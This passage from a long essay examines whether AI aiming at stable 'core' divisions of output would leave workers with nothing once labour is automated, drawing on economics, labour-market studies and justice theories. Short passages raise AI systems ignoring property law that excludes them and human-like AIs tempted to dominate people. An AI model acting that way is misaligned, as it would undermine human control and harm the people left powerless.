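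Software is the easiest of these to get. An open-weight model is an AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best of them, such as the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot, are some months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. A group that left with a copy of Kimi would hardly be returning to the pre-AGI world, and no owner could take the copy away by changing a price or closing an account.

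A group that left with free AGI software would still need compute to run it. Restrepo likens AGI to a recipe that turns compute into work. In the example, the free software makes the group with 36 units exactly as productive alone as it is in the wider economy, so that group could leave without losing anything, but it adds nothing to the 2 for the group without compute. Open weights therefore protect people who own computers, or who can rent them from someone with no reason to refuse. This protection also depends on companies continuing to publish weights, although a group can keep whatever it has already downloaded.

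### When the data centre wants the garden

Land and energy are a bigger problem for the argument. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. Thompson and colleagues make the same objection, using rare earth minerals as their example. They write that the result would hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

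Suppose a tenant's garden yields 1, of which 0.4 goes to rent. A data centre operator then offers 2 for the plot. The landlord accepts and is 1.6 better off, while the tenant loses the 0.6 that was left after rent. If the tenant had owned the plot, the same offer would have raised the tenant's outside option from 1 to 2.

Restrepo answers in a footnote that even with scarce land, the total of wages and rents still rises. In the garden, it has doubled from 1 to 2. He adds that we own these other resources just as we own our labour. This is true of humanity as a whole, but tenants and landlords are different people. His better reply is that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, which would hold down rents. It is an open question whether that supply would grow faster than AGI's own demand for it, and the answer matters a lot to people who rent their homes and buy their food.

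### Things that only people can make

Even under full automation, machines may not be able to supply everything people want. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people want some things from other people because those people are human. He expects listeners to keep preferring human podcasters, art to gain value from being made by a human, and courtship and status to support an economy of their own. He also notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810, but only about 1% did two centuries later. By then, people had taken up kinds of work that nobody could have described in advance.

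The historical record gives this view strong but limited support. According to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. But the people who left farming moved to work that machines of the time couldn't do. Thompson's case depends on the claim that customers are paying for the human presence itself.

If that is right, workers are not null players, since a coalition of owners without them would lack something it wants. Restrepo thinks that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, and asks who would insist on a human therapist when they could have a tireless team of artificial ones. Thompson and colleagues doubt this is true of sport, where people pay to watch the athlete's struggle.

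Much then depends on how owners spend their growing incomes. If they always spent 5% on things that only people can provide, labour's share could never fall below 5%, and wages would grow with the economy. Restrepo's result holds only if that percentage shrinks towards zero. As Thompson and colleagues note, people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, which is some evidence against this.

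However, the money might reach very few people. A podcast can serve a million listeners as easily as a hundred, so one more podcaster adds little when there are already plenty. In the core, nobody gets more than they add. Care, teaching and live performance would spread the income more widely because each person can serve only a limited number of others.

Thompson also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material desires are met. Ownership wouldn't matter if goods were free, but in Restrepo's model compute always has a price because it always has another use, and someone with nothing to trade can't pay even a low price.

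### Does labour's share really go to zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the extreme case will arrive. His *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) answers an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who expect AI to make inequality grow without limit unless governments tax capital heavily. Albrecht argues that labour's share can reach zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital keeps growing faster than labour for ever.

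Capital keeps growing only if its return covers wear and obsolescence and rewards savers for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder, because next year's chips reduce the value of this year's. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might plausibly lose 30% of its value a year. If savers also want 3%, each new machine has to return 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, for example because land runs short, capital stops growing, and labour might keep 20% or 30% of output.

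In the nursing example, halving the cost of building compute could decide whether the stock of it shrinks or grows. A unit of compute adds 0.25 a year. If it costs 1 to build, the return is 25% and owners will let their stock run down. If it costs 0.5, the return is 50% and they will keep building for ever. Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit, so Albrecht has found an important gap in the argument. Thompson and colleagues find the same gap and want models that explain where the compute comes from.

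Albrecht also writes that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it, which is less convincing. In Restrepo's model, machines are close to perfect substitutes for labour, yet a worker still earns the value of the compute their work saves. Labour becomes worthless only when the machine that could replace it costs next to nothing to run.

Albrecht also opposes taxing capital before that extreme is reached, because he expects workers to bear the cost. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, a tax leads them to build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. This holds only while machines make workers more productive. In the last two rows of the table they no longer do, so having fewer machines would leave the wage at 1.

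### Whether the garden stays yours

All these models assume that people keep what they own. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the unstated assumptions in Trammell and Patel's essay: that humans continue to hold most of the capital, that they stay in control of their decisions, and that everyone respects private property indefinitely and at any scale. He says the conclusions follow easily from these assumptions, but he sees no reason to grant them. If AI systems are allowed to own property, they could outcompete human investors, and if they aren't, they might have little reason to respect a law that excludes them.

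Ben Thompson has a similar doubt. He finds it odd to imagine AI with such powers still obeying both its owners and the property law of 2025.

Mowshowitz is less fair to Albrecht when he accuses him of asking how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it already has. Albrecht says explicitly that he is writing about the transition to that world, when labour still has value. But the objection about property does expose the weakest point in the separation argument, which is that a group can leave with its land and computers only if the others let it. A community that could once have deterred robbery by stopping work loses that defence when nobody needs its work.

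Thompson and colleagues fear that the shareholders of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then not be paid even the value their work adds. A competitive wage depends on someone enforcing the contract.

### What the labour market shows so far

No existing economy is close to full automation, but economic data may show whether demand for labour has begun to weaken. The most detailed evidence comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and divided them into fifths.

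Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs, and the gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in jobs where people use AI to assist with tasks.

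Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the effect is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP firms. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed when an earlier version of the paper reported a 16% decline. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens one of the main rival explanations, that higher rates caused it.

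French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 note for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

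The AI explanation has less support in Canada. A Statistics Canada study in November 2026 found little evidence that AI was responsible for a decline in youth hiring, according to the MoneySense headline *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Earlier that year, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada, however, finds that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble getting work since 2019 than those in less exposed ones, while the rates at which people leave or lose their jobs have stayed about equal.

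Taken together, these studies suggest that a mass loss of jobs up to mid-2026 is very unlikely, and that some harm to people starting their careers is fairly likely. They provide much less evidence about full automation. In the nursing example, the wage is at its highest, 2.5, just before computers learn the last task. An economist there would see high wages, full employment and rising output, and could not tell from those figures that the wage was about to fall to 1. We would expect strong demand for labour today both if people will always be needed and if AI still has most of the work to learn.

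Employers can also be slow to use what already exists. Tawil reports that on 220 professional tasks, expert judges rated the answers of a model released in March 2026 as equal to or better than human work 83% of the time. Yet the French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) gives firms' modest use of AI as one reason no study can yet measure its total effect on jobs.

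An occupation in which AI can do every task at a known cost would provide a sharper test of Restrepo's theory. Pay there should fall to the price of the compute that replaces a worker and then stop falling. In the American data, firms have so far adjusted by hiring fewer young people and have left base pay largely unchanged.

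## The view that only agreements the powerful will keep are worth aiming at

If wages fall to the price of the compute that could replace a worker, the core will guarantee very little to people who own only their labour. Some would still have AI aim for the core. Their practical reason is that compute owners will reject or later abandon any arrangement that gives them less than they could get alone. Their moral reason is a theory that justice consists of terms that benefit everyone who accepts them. On that theory, people who contribute nothing to others have no claim of justice.

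### Why a shared system has to attract its owners

Suppose two nations are deciding whether to build one very powerful AI system together. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, argues that unless sharing appeals to both of them, it is moot whose values the shared system "ought" to serve, because they will build separate systems instead. They may also race each other, which leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, summarizes the paper in *New paper* (2017) and describes the aim as finding policies that each party prefers to racing.

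Critch looks for efficient policies, where no party can do better without another doing worse. But a policy of serving one nation and ignoring the other would also be efficient, and the ignored nation would never agree to it. For both to agree, each nation must get at least what it expects if talks fail. MIRI lists this condition first among the problems Critch's work leaves open. With only two parties, the core is the set of efficient policies that meet this condition.

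Suppose each of two nations would get 40 by racing, allowing for the risk of disaster, and they could get 100 in total by cooperating. Any split that gives each between 40 and 60 is stable. Used this way, stability rules out the other splits but doesn't rank the stable ones, so the nations could choose among those by need, by equality or by tossing a coin.

### Bets inside the bargain

Critch's main result concerns parties who disagree about the facts. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy in advance, although one of them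 will get nothing.

A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could not let both of them expect a utility of 27. It would always give the cake to Alice if she had more than two thirds of the weight, give it to Bob if she had less than one third, and cut it in half if her weight was in between.

Critch proves that an AI following an efficient policy has to judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs and multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to whatever it observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the AI multiplies her weight by 0.9 and his by 0.1. She then has 90% of the total weight, so she gets the cake. If they had agreed about the odds, their weights would not have changed.

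Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), tried the rule on a simulated agent that moved around a grid on behalf of two principals, their term for the people an AI serves. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work. The second wanted goal 2 and believed that one move in five would fail. The agent set off for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row, a run to which the second principal would have given a probability of only 0.8^8, or about 17%. In another run, the first move failed. The first principal had thought that impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

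This matters to people who misjudge how fast AI will advance. Suppose the workshop's owner is 90% sure that AI will run the workshop within ten years, and the workers are 90% sure that it won't. They start with equal weights, the workers counting as one party. If AI does end up running the workshop, an efficient bargain gives the owner nine times the workers' weight when the workers' labour loses its value. The workers would have agreed to this and expected to gain from it. Workers who saw automation coming, and whose employer doubted it, could make the opposite bet and gain weight when they needed it.

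The loser also has to accept the result. Critch and Russell (2017) write in *Servant of Many Masters* that such contracts could make negotiations more successful as long as the parties still uphold them once they know who won. In the grid experiment, the second principal's expected reward dropped sharply when the agent turned away from goal 2, and Desai and colleagues note that a party in this position may be tempted to end cooperation. An owner who had lost a bet to the workers and could run the workshop alone would be able to do so.

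### Letting everyone trade

A broader proposal would bring AI systems into the network of voluntary exchange that people already use, with no single system deciding for everybody. Its supporters argue that this network has long let people with conflicting aims work together, because anyone can refuse a deal. They would strengthen computer security so that no AI could simply take what it wanted, and keep each system small enough for the others to restrain it. An AI's goals would then matter less, since it could pursue them only through deals that others accepted.

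Supporters of this view also expect people to keep something to sell. Even an AI that did everything better than people could gain by specialising and paying them to do some of its work. By the same reasoning, workers in Restrepo's model earn a wage equal to the value of the compute they save. The gain disappears if finding and supervising a worker costs more than the compute the worker saves.

Critics reply that people make systematic mistakes about what is good for them, and that a superintelligent trading partner could exploit these mistakes without forcing anyone. Suppose a worker owns a garden that yields 1 a year, and the AI persuades them to sell it for 2. Three years later the worker is worse off than if they had kept the garden, and once the money is gone the core guarantees them nothing.

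To prevent the sale, somebody would have to know which trades are good for a person who wants to make them. Anyone who knew that would have solved much of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to act on human values, and voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid that problem. The core has the same weakness, because a group that an AI has misled about its prospects may accept a bad division or reject a good one.

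### How much the limit leaves open

While the workshop still needs workers, the core allows each worker any wage from 1 to 4, so an owner who insisted on paying 1 could not defend that wage as the only feasible one.

Once AI does all the work and the gardens still yield 1 each, only (100, 1, 1) is stable. Supporters of limiting the choice to stable agreements may mean to rank those agreements by some other principle, but here the limit alone determines the outcome because it leaves only one option. They would have to defend (100, 1, 1) on its merits or admit that in this case only the owner's power selects it.

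But the core shrinks to that single point only if the owner can leave for free. Suppose leaving the shared system would cost the owner 5, perhaps for building a rival. The owner is then worth 95 alone and 96 with one worker, and the workers can get up to 7 between them instead of 2. One stable division is now (95, 3.5, 3.5). Anyone who values stability for practical reasons should therefore want a realistic estimate of what leaving would cost. Open-weight models may reduce how much the workers can gain this way, because the free software that helps a group with a few computers leave also makes it cheaper for a large owner to set up a rival system.

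The fear of a race also supports a weaker test than the core. Suppose two nations would get 40 each by racing and 100 in total by working together, and a third has no compute and contributes nothing. If the three divide the 100 as (45, 45, 10), neither of the first two would rather race, so the division meets Critch's condition. But the division is outside the core, because the first two could drop the third and share its 10.

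Someone who mainly wants to prevent a race therefore has a reason to give each of the first two nations at least 40. To justify giving the third nothing, they would also need to show that the first two could easily make a new agreement without it. If changing the system's instructions took the consent of all three, the third nation might keep its 10. This doesn't help the workers when a single owner can make 100 alone at no cost, because that owner would reject any smaller amount under either test.

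### Justice as mutual advantage

Supporters of the practical argument can accept it with regret, thinking that the workers deserve more but that nobody is in a position to give it to them. The philosopher David Gauthier offers a theory on which the workers have no claim to more.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, derives morality from the terms on which self-interested people would rationally agree to cooperate. His bargainers know what they own and what they can do, whereas the social contract theorist John Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would turn out to be.

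The argument begins with a baseline, which is what each person brings to the bargain. The economist James Buchanan took the baseline to be whatever people would end up with if they did not cooperate, which might include the proceeds of robbery. John Harsanyi took it to be what they would have if they carried out their threats. Gauthier rejects both because he thinks the baseline must exclude anything people gain by making others worse off. To apply this condition, which he calls the proviso, he compares each person's situation with what it would have been if the other person had not been there.

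The next step is to find the surplus, which is what people can produce together beyond what they could produce separately. Gauthier's theory divides only this surplus, so Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls it a partial theory of distributive justice.

Each person first claims as much of the surplus as they could get, and then everyone makes concessions. A person's relative concession is the fraction of their claim that they give up. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. In the workshop before AI, the baseline is (0, 1, 1) and the surplus is 8. If each person claims all 8, each gets a third of it and gives up two thirds. A worker then has about 3.67, as under Nash bargaining.

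Finally, Gauthier has to explain why anyone would keep to these terms when they could gain by cheating. He answers that people can often tell who is disposed to keep agreements, and they refuse to cooperate with those who aren't. This gives a selfish person a good reason to become trustworthy, but only towards people whose cooperation is worth having.

Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, warns that unfairness in the starting position is likely to carry through the bargaining into the outcome. With AI in the workshop, no surplus remains to bargain over, so the workers end up where they started, with any unfairness in that position intact.

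The proviso appears to allow the data centre's owner to take the water even if the workers' gardens fail as a result. The owner would have had the water if the workers had not been there, so the owner harms them without gaining anything from their presence. The proviso would forbid the owner to force the workers to dig the channel, since the owner would then profit from their being there. The workers would have a better case if they already had a right to the water, but then that right, and not the proviso, would be protecting them, and someone would have to explain where it came from.

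People accept the proviso in order to cooperate with one another, so an owner who expects to gain nothing from the workers has no selfish reason to accept it.

### Creatures too weak to resist

David Hume reached a similar conclusion in 1751. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no property of their own, only possessions they kept with our permission.

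Hume asks whether people can resist, while Gauthier asks whether they are useful. Workers who add nothing to output but could still blockade a data centre would belong to Hume's society. If they could not blockade it either, both theories would exclude them.

Both philosophers accept that some people could fall outside justice. Hume calls this "the necessary consequence" of such great inequality, and Gauthier acknowledges that his morality differs from what people learn from parents and teachers. In *Hume on Resentment*, Baier (1980) argues that Hume had the position of women in mind when he wrote this passage. She also points out that children make no laws but can have rights under laws that adults agree on. By the same reasoning, compute owners could agree among themselves that everyone has a right to an income. Baier's most charitable reading of Hume is that the weak cannot depend on the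 strong to grant them such rights.

The remaining possibility is kindness. Hume believed that people naturally prefer others to be happy rather than miserable, even when they gain nothing from it. In the automated workshop, kindness would also require little of the owner. After the gardens fail, an owner with 100 could replace everything the workers had lost by giving away 2.

Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, concludes that this feeling doesn't give enough protection. As she reads Hume, people can sympathise with anyone but mostly help those close to them, and nobody counts as vicious for failing to help a stranger. Hume did think the rich have a duty to share with people in need. But the need for protection can grow while the number of people able or willing to provide it falls. Automation could produce this combination if it left many people without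 an income and a few with most of the wealth.

Gauthier hopes that people who cooperate on good terms will come to care about one another for their own sake. This seems plausible for colleagues and neighbours. But if he is right, the end of cooperation could also weaken the affection that people without useful work would then depend on.

Self-interest may lead the powerful to give some of the help that they would not give out of kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* describes an argument by Lawrence Becker that even a "tough crowd" of selfish bargainers would agree to provide for people with disabilities, because they or someone they love may one day need the help. According to the article, the tough crowd probably would not be as generous as Becker expects. An owner who might go bankrupt has a similar reason to support an income for people without work,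 but that reason weakens as the owner's fortune becomes more secure.

### Equal power between people and machines

Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, applies Hume's condition to AI itself. He considers AIs with a moral psychology like ours, which he thinks would plausibly be persons with rights. Such AIs would share our selfishness and weakness of will. They would be tempted to dominate us if they were far more capable than we are, and we would be tempted to abuse them if we kept them in check with kill switches.

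Hume and Rawls thought that justice is realistic only where people have roughly similar powers. Arvan thinks rough equality of power is plausibly necessary for justice between humans and human-like AIs, but not sufficient. He observes that tyrannies have tended to fall in the long run because no human is vastly more capable than everyone else, and that this safeguard would disappear if either humans or AIs gained an overwhelming advantage.

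He sees no easy way to keep the two sides roughly equal. Limiting how intelligent an AI may become could wrong the AI, if it is a person. Enhancing people to keep up could start an arms race, and mass surveillance of AIs raises its own questions of justice. A similar worry applies between people who control powerful AI and people who don't, even if the AI is only a tool.

Arvan agrees with Hume that the strong are unlikely to restrain themselves, but he thinks they owe the weak more than kindness. He writes that enslaving AIs who were persons would be a moral horror, even if we had programmed them to be unable to object. On his account, a group that loses its power can still be treated unjustly, though it may have no realistic hope of just treatment.

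## The view that claims do not depend on usefulness

Many philosophers share Arvan's belief that the powerful can treat the weak unjustly even when the weak have nothing to offer them. They think people have claims on one another because of what they need, or simply because they are persons. If that is right, a stable division can still deny people what justice requires, and an AI that aimed only at the core would have the wrong goal.

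The philosopher Allen Buchanan names the two sides in a 1990 article, partly reprinted in Farrelly (2004), *Contemporary Political Theory*. Under justice as reciprocity, a person has a right to a share of society's resources only if they contribute, or at least could contribute, to what people gain by cooperating. Under subject-centred justice, the right comes from features of the person, such as their needs, regardless of their power to help or harm others.

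Buchanan agrees that contributing can create rights. People who build something together may have a claim on it that nobody else has. But everyone could also have a right to some minimum share of society's resources. He objects only to the idea that contribution is the sole source of rights. If it were, someone born with a disability so severe that they could never contribute would have no right to even the most basic support in a rich society.

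### Who decides what is useful

Buchanan also argues that contribution can't settle who has a claim, because whether people can contribute depends on how a society chooses to cooperate. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to handle the contracts and written instructions of a highly literate society, but could take a full part in a society of hunter-gatherers. More complex arrangements often produce more, so people who can cope with them have a reason to prefer them even if others can no longer take part. Choosing an arrangement means deciding whose interests count for more. A theory that covers only what contributors owe one another can't guide that choice, because the choice determines who the contributors are.

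The village with the workshop might face such a choice between two AI systems. The first runs the workshop alone, so the three people make 102 in total, counting the gardens. The second needs human operators, so the owner makes nothing alone, 60 with one worker and 90 with both. In the core, a worker gets exactly 1 under the first system and anything from 1 to 90 − 60 = 30 under the second.

The village can use the core to test a division under either system, but not to choose between the systems. Choosing the first because the workers contribute nothing would be circular, since they contribute nothing only under that system. A better reason is that the first system makes 12 more. If the village would have divided the 90 as (50, 20, 20), it could switch systems and divide the 102 as (62, 20, 20), leaving nobody worse off. But the owner would block that division under the first system.

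A defender of the core has a good answer to part of this. If the owner is free to buy the first system, the owner is worth 100 whatever the village prefers. Buchanan's argument therefore works only where other people have some say in what the owner may do. They usually do, because the owner's title to the machine depends on the rules of property, markets and contracts, which, as the philosopher Samuel Freeman points out, politics specifies and enforces.

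### Rawls and Barry on bargaining power

Another objection is that v measures power, and power does not justify a larger share. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, gives the example of Marty and Mary, who will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it and nothing if they can't. Marty is desperate for money and Mary hardly cares. She refuses anything less than $75, so he accepts $25. Both gain, and the division is in the core, but so is every other division of the $100, including one that gives Marty $1.

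John Rawls rejected this way of dividing things. "To each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice," he wrote. He thought a principle of justice should settle people's claims by relevant facts about them, and that the ability to intimidate others or hold out longer isn't a relevant fact. He derived his own principles from an imagined choice in which nobody knows who they will turn out to be, so someone who could be either Marty or Mary has no threat to use. Rawls argued that people in this position would begin with equal shares and accept an inequality only if it did the most for those who had least. He called this rule the difference principle.

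In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry contrasts two accounts of justice. In the first, justice consists of limits on self-interest that everyone gains by accepting. In the second, justice is impartiality, which keeps bargaining advantages out of the choice of principles. The core belongs with the first account because it starts from what each group can get for itself.

According to Lister's *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010), Barry's main objection to the first account was that very powerful people can dominate others instead of cooperating with them. Terms that only have to improve on domination can still be deeply unjust. The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested a middle position, in which people are committed to treating well those who treat them well, on principle and not just for gain. Barry replied that this would still exclude anyone who had no benefits to give.

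### People who already cannot work

Even before full automation, we can see how a society treats people whose labour adds nothing. Someone who can't work and owns nothing is a null player, and the core guarantees them nothing. Philosophers therefore often use disability to test theories that base justice on agreement or mutual advantage.

Buchanan argues that justice as reciprocity fails this test. Common-sense morality holds that people who cannot contribute can still suffer injustice, and American law gives all persons the same basic rights whether or not they contribute. Rich countries also pay disability benefits. A defender of reciprocity could reply that these beliefs and laws are mistaken, as Gauthier's theory implies. But then an affluent society would do no injustice to a disabled person by leaving them to starve, which is much less plausible than the theory being wrong.

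In a related argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martha Nussbaum warns that a society which assumes people with disabilities are unproductive may deny them the things that would let them produce. Suppose a third worker, who uses a wheelchair, could add 3 to the original workshop's output if the others spent 2 on a ramp. If they assume the new worker would add nothing, they won't build it, and the worker will add nothing. A correct v includes the gain of 1 from the ramp in the worth of all four, so the core is not at fault. But an AI that estimated v from what people produce today would leave that gain out. It could make the same mistake about workers who would be useful with tools that nobody has designed yet.

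Nussbaum would judge a society by what its members can do and be, and would guarantee everyone an "ample social minimum". That approach covers people whose labour is useless under any arrangement, whereas the ramp helps only people who have something to contribute.

The comparison with disability has limits. Today, many contributors support a smaller number of people, and most contributors could become disabled themselves. Full automation might leave a few owners supporting almost everyone else, with little fear of needing support themselves, though they would have far more to give.

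Disability policy also suggests that people can recognise a claim but do little to meet it. In 2009, almost 20 years after the Americans with Disabilities Act became law, 19.2% of Americans with disabilities had jobs, compared with 64.5% of other Americans. Researchers using data from 1996 to 1999 estimated that almost half of working-age adults who were poor for a year or more had at least one disability. So the disability comparison strongly supports the claim that people have rights even if they are not useful, but gives much weaker support to the hope that others will treat them well.

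### Keeping reciprocity for those who can cooperate

Stark and Lister both give reciprocity a place in justice but deny that it excludes people who can't contribute. In *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, Stark (2007) wants a theory to meet the needs of people who can't contribute and give contributors a proper return. She would apply the difference principle among people able to cooperate and guarantee everyone else a social minimum. In her later article, she argues that personhood gives everyone a claim to justice, while reciprocity applies only among those able to cooperate.

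That article also separates a strict sense of mutual advantage from a relaxed one. Both require all contributors to gain from a scheme, but only the relaxed sense allows others to gain too. The relaxed sense helps the workers only if gains are measured from a suitable starting point. If the starting point is what the owner could make alone, the owner must get at least 100 and the workers can share only the 2 that they grow themselves. Rawls starts from equal shares instead. An equal split of the 102 gives each person 34, so the owner gains whenever their share is more than 34.

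Stark was writing about a fairly small group of people who can't cooperate, such as those with severe brain injuries. But she defines their inability relative to a society's technology, so full automation could extend it to nearly everyone who lives by work. In the automated workshop, the difference principle would then apply only to the owner, and both workers would rely on the minimum. Stark's approach would still protect them, but how well would depend on how high the minimum was set.

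Lister argues that reciprocity limits what we owe to people who are unwilling to do their part, but not what we owe to people who are unable to. Refusing to contribute can show a lack of respect for others, but being unable to contribute doesn't. So on his view, a worker who is willing to contribute but whose labour nobody needs keeps the same claim as any other member of society.

Applying this to AI raises two difficulties. First, Lister thinks a principle as egalitarian as Rawls's makes sense only for the benefits of cooperation, and the owner may say that nobody else cooperated in making the 100. The workers can reply, using Freeman's point about property, that the owner relies on laws that other people uphold. Second, Lister thinks people need to share fairly only within institutions that assure them others would do the same. Without such institutions, they owe one another aid and some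 help in building them. A displaced worker in a country that owned no AI could therefore have a much weaker claim than one who lived beside the data centre.

### Other ways to divide 102

Instead of aiming at the core, an AI could guarantee everyone a minimum, try to maximise total welfare with equal weight for each person, or give priority to whoever is worst off. The table shows what each rule would do with the 102, using an invented minimum of 10.

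| Rule | Owner | Each worker | What the owner would gain by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum of 10 for everyone | 82 | 10 | 18 |
| Equal weight for everyone's welfare | 34 | 34 | 66 |
| Priority to the worst off | 34 | 34 | 66 |

The owner would block every division except the first. A minimum of 1 would be stable, but it would give the workers only what their gardens already yield.

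Equal weight leads to equal shares only if an extra unit of money does people less good the more they have. If every unit did everyone the same amount of good, all divisions of 102 would produce the same total welfare, and the rule would rank (100, 1, 1) as high as equal shares. The table assumes that a person's welfare is the square root of their income.

The last two rules give different results when people have different needs. Suppose one worker falls ill and gets only half as much welfare as the others from any given income.

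| Rule | Owner | Healthy worker | Ill worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 45.3 | 45.3 | 11.3 |
| Priority to the worst off | 17 | 17 | 68 |

Maximising total welfare takes money from the ill worker because the money does more good elsewhere. So this rule can also fail people with disabilities, although it gives everyone equal weight and ignores what they produce. Giving priority to the worst off directs money to the ill worker instead, and the result can be extreme. If the illness cut the worker's welfare to a tenth, the priority rule would give that worker 100 and the other two people 1 each. Lister doubts that justice could require a society to spend everything on ever smaller improvements for its most disabled member. He would pay for the services and adaptations that let people live as equals, which is closer to a generous minimum.

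Priority to the worst off can also permit inequality. If the owner neglected the AI unless they received at least 50, and output then fell to 60, equal shares would be only 20 each, so the difference principle would favour (50, 26, 26). It would also favour that division over (200, 25, 25), because it ranks divisions first by their lowest share. The economist John Harsanyi questioned whether a rational person would choose so cautiously, and a rule that maximised total welfare would favour (200, 25, 25).

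Some critics think that such rules give too much to people who choose not to work. In Farrelly's account, the philosopher Richard Arneson compares a law graduate who decides to live as a poor artist with an unskilled labourer who never had the chance to earn much. The difference principle may count both among the worst off, but Arneson thinks only the labourer deserves the help. The objection is fair while lawyers are useful. Once labour adds nothing, the artist's choice deprives nobody of anything, and there is much less reason to make support depend on willingness to work.

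### If the owner refuses

A defender of stability can say that a standard protects no one if the powerful won't honour it. Cai, in *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice*, would treat this as a claim about feasibility, which doesn't settle what justice requires. Even Rawls took feasibility seriously, since he thought a conception of justice must "generate its own support", meaning that people who live under it should come to want to comply. But a society could pass that test even if some members would be richer on their own, as long as their sense of justice kept them from leaving.

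Drawing on models of how social norms evolve, Cai argues that people's current habits of reciprocity are only a soft constraint, because institutions that share risks can make those habits more generous. This argument is more promising for a society in which most people still need one another than for an owner who could live comfortably without anyone's cooperation.

A stronger reply is that workers in the automated workshop lose no income by asking for more than the core gives them. Before AI, if a worker insisted on 5, the owner and the other worker could leave together, and the first worker's income would fall from as much as 4 to the 1 that a garden yields. With AI, if both workers insist on 10 and the owner leaves, each still has a garden worth 1, the same amount the core would have given them. They could still lose if the owner retaliated, for example by taking their water, or if the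 quarrel led to a dangerous conflict between rival AI systems. Those would be reasons for caution, but they come from what the owner might do to the workers, not from the owner leaving.

The owner's 100 also depends on the AI being willing to work for the owner on any terms. If its designers built it to top up each worker's income to 10, it would pay them 18 in total. If replacing it would cost the owner more than 18, the owner would do better to keep it, and (82, 10, 10) would be stable. An owner choosing freely wouldn't buy such a system, so someone else would have to require it. The AI's goal would then help determine which divisions were stable, rather than being determined by stability.

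### Consent and having no alternative

People may accept an agreement because they have nothing better, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128*, an article on Barry's argument, points out. Such an agreement can benefit both sides and last, and still be unjust. Stability therefore doesn't show that the terms are just, though it appeals to many people because it looks like consent.

Staying is evidence of consent only if people who objected would have left. After the gardens fail, the workers can't do better by leaving, whether they receive 0 or 34. They would stay whether they thought the division fair or hated it, so we can't infer what they think of it from their staying.

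A rough measure of a person's power to refuse is the fraction of all possible divisions that they could block alone. The figures below are based on every division being equally likely.

| | Before AI | AI runs the workshop | The gardens fail as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0% | 99.96% | all but one division |
| One worker | 19% | 2% | 0% |

Before AI, the owner needed a worker's help to block any division. Afterwards, the owner can block almost every division alone, while a worker can block only those that pay them less than they could get from a garden. If an AI finds that (100, 1, 1) is stable, this means that the owner has no reason to leave and the workers have no better alternative.

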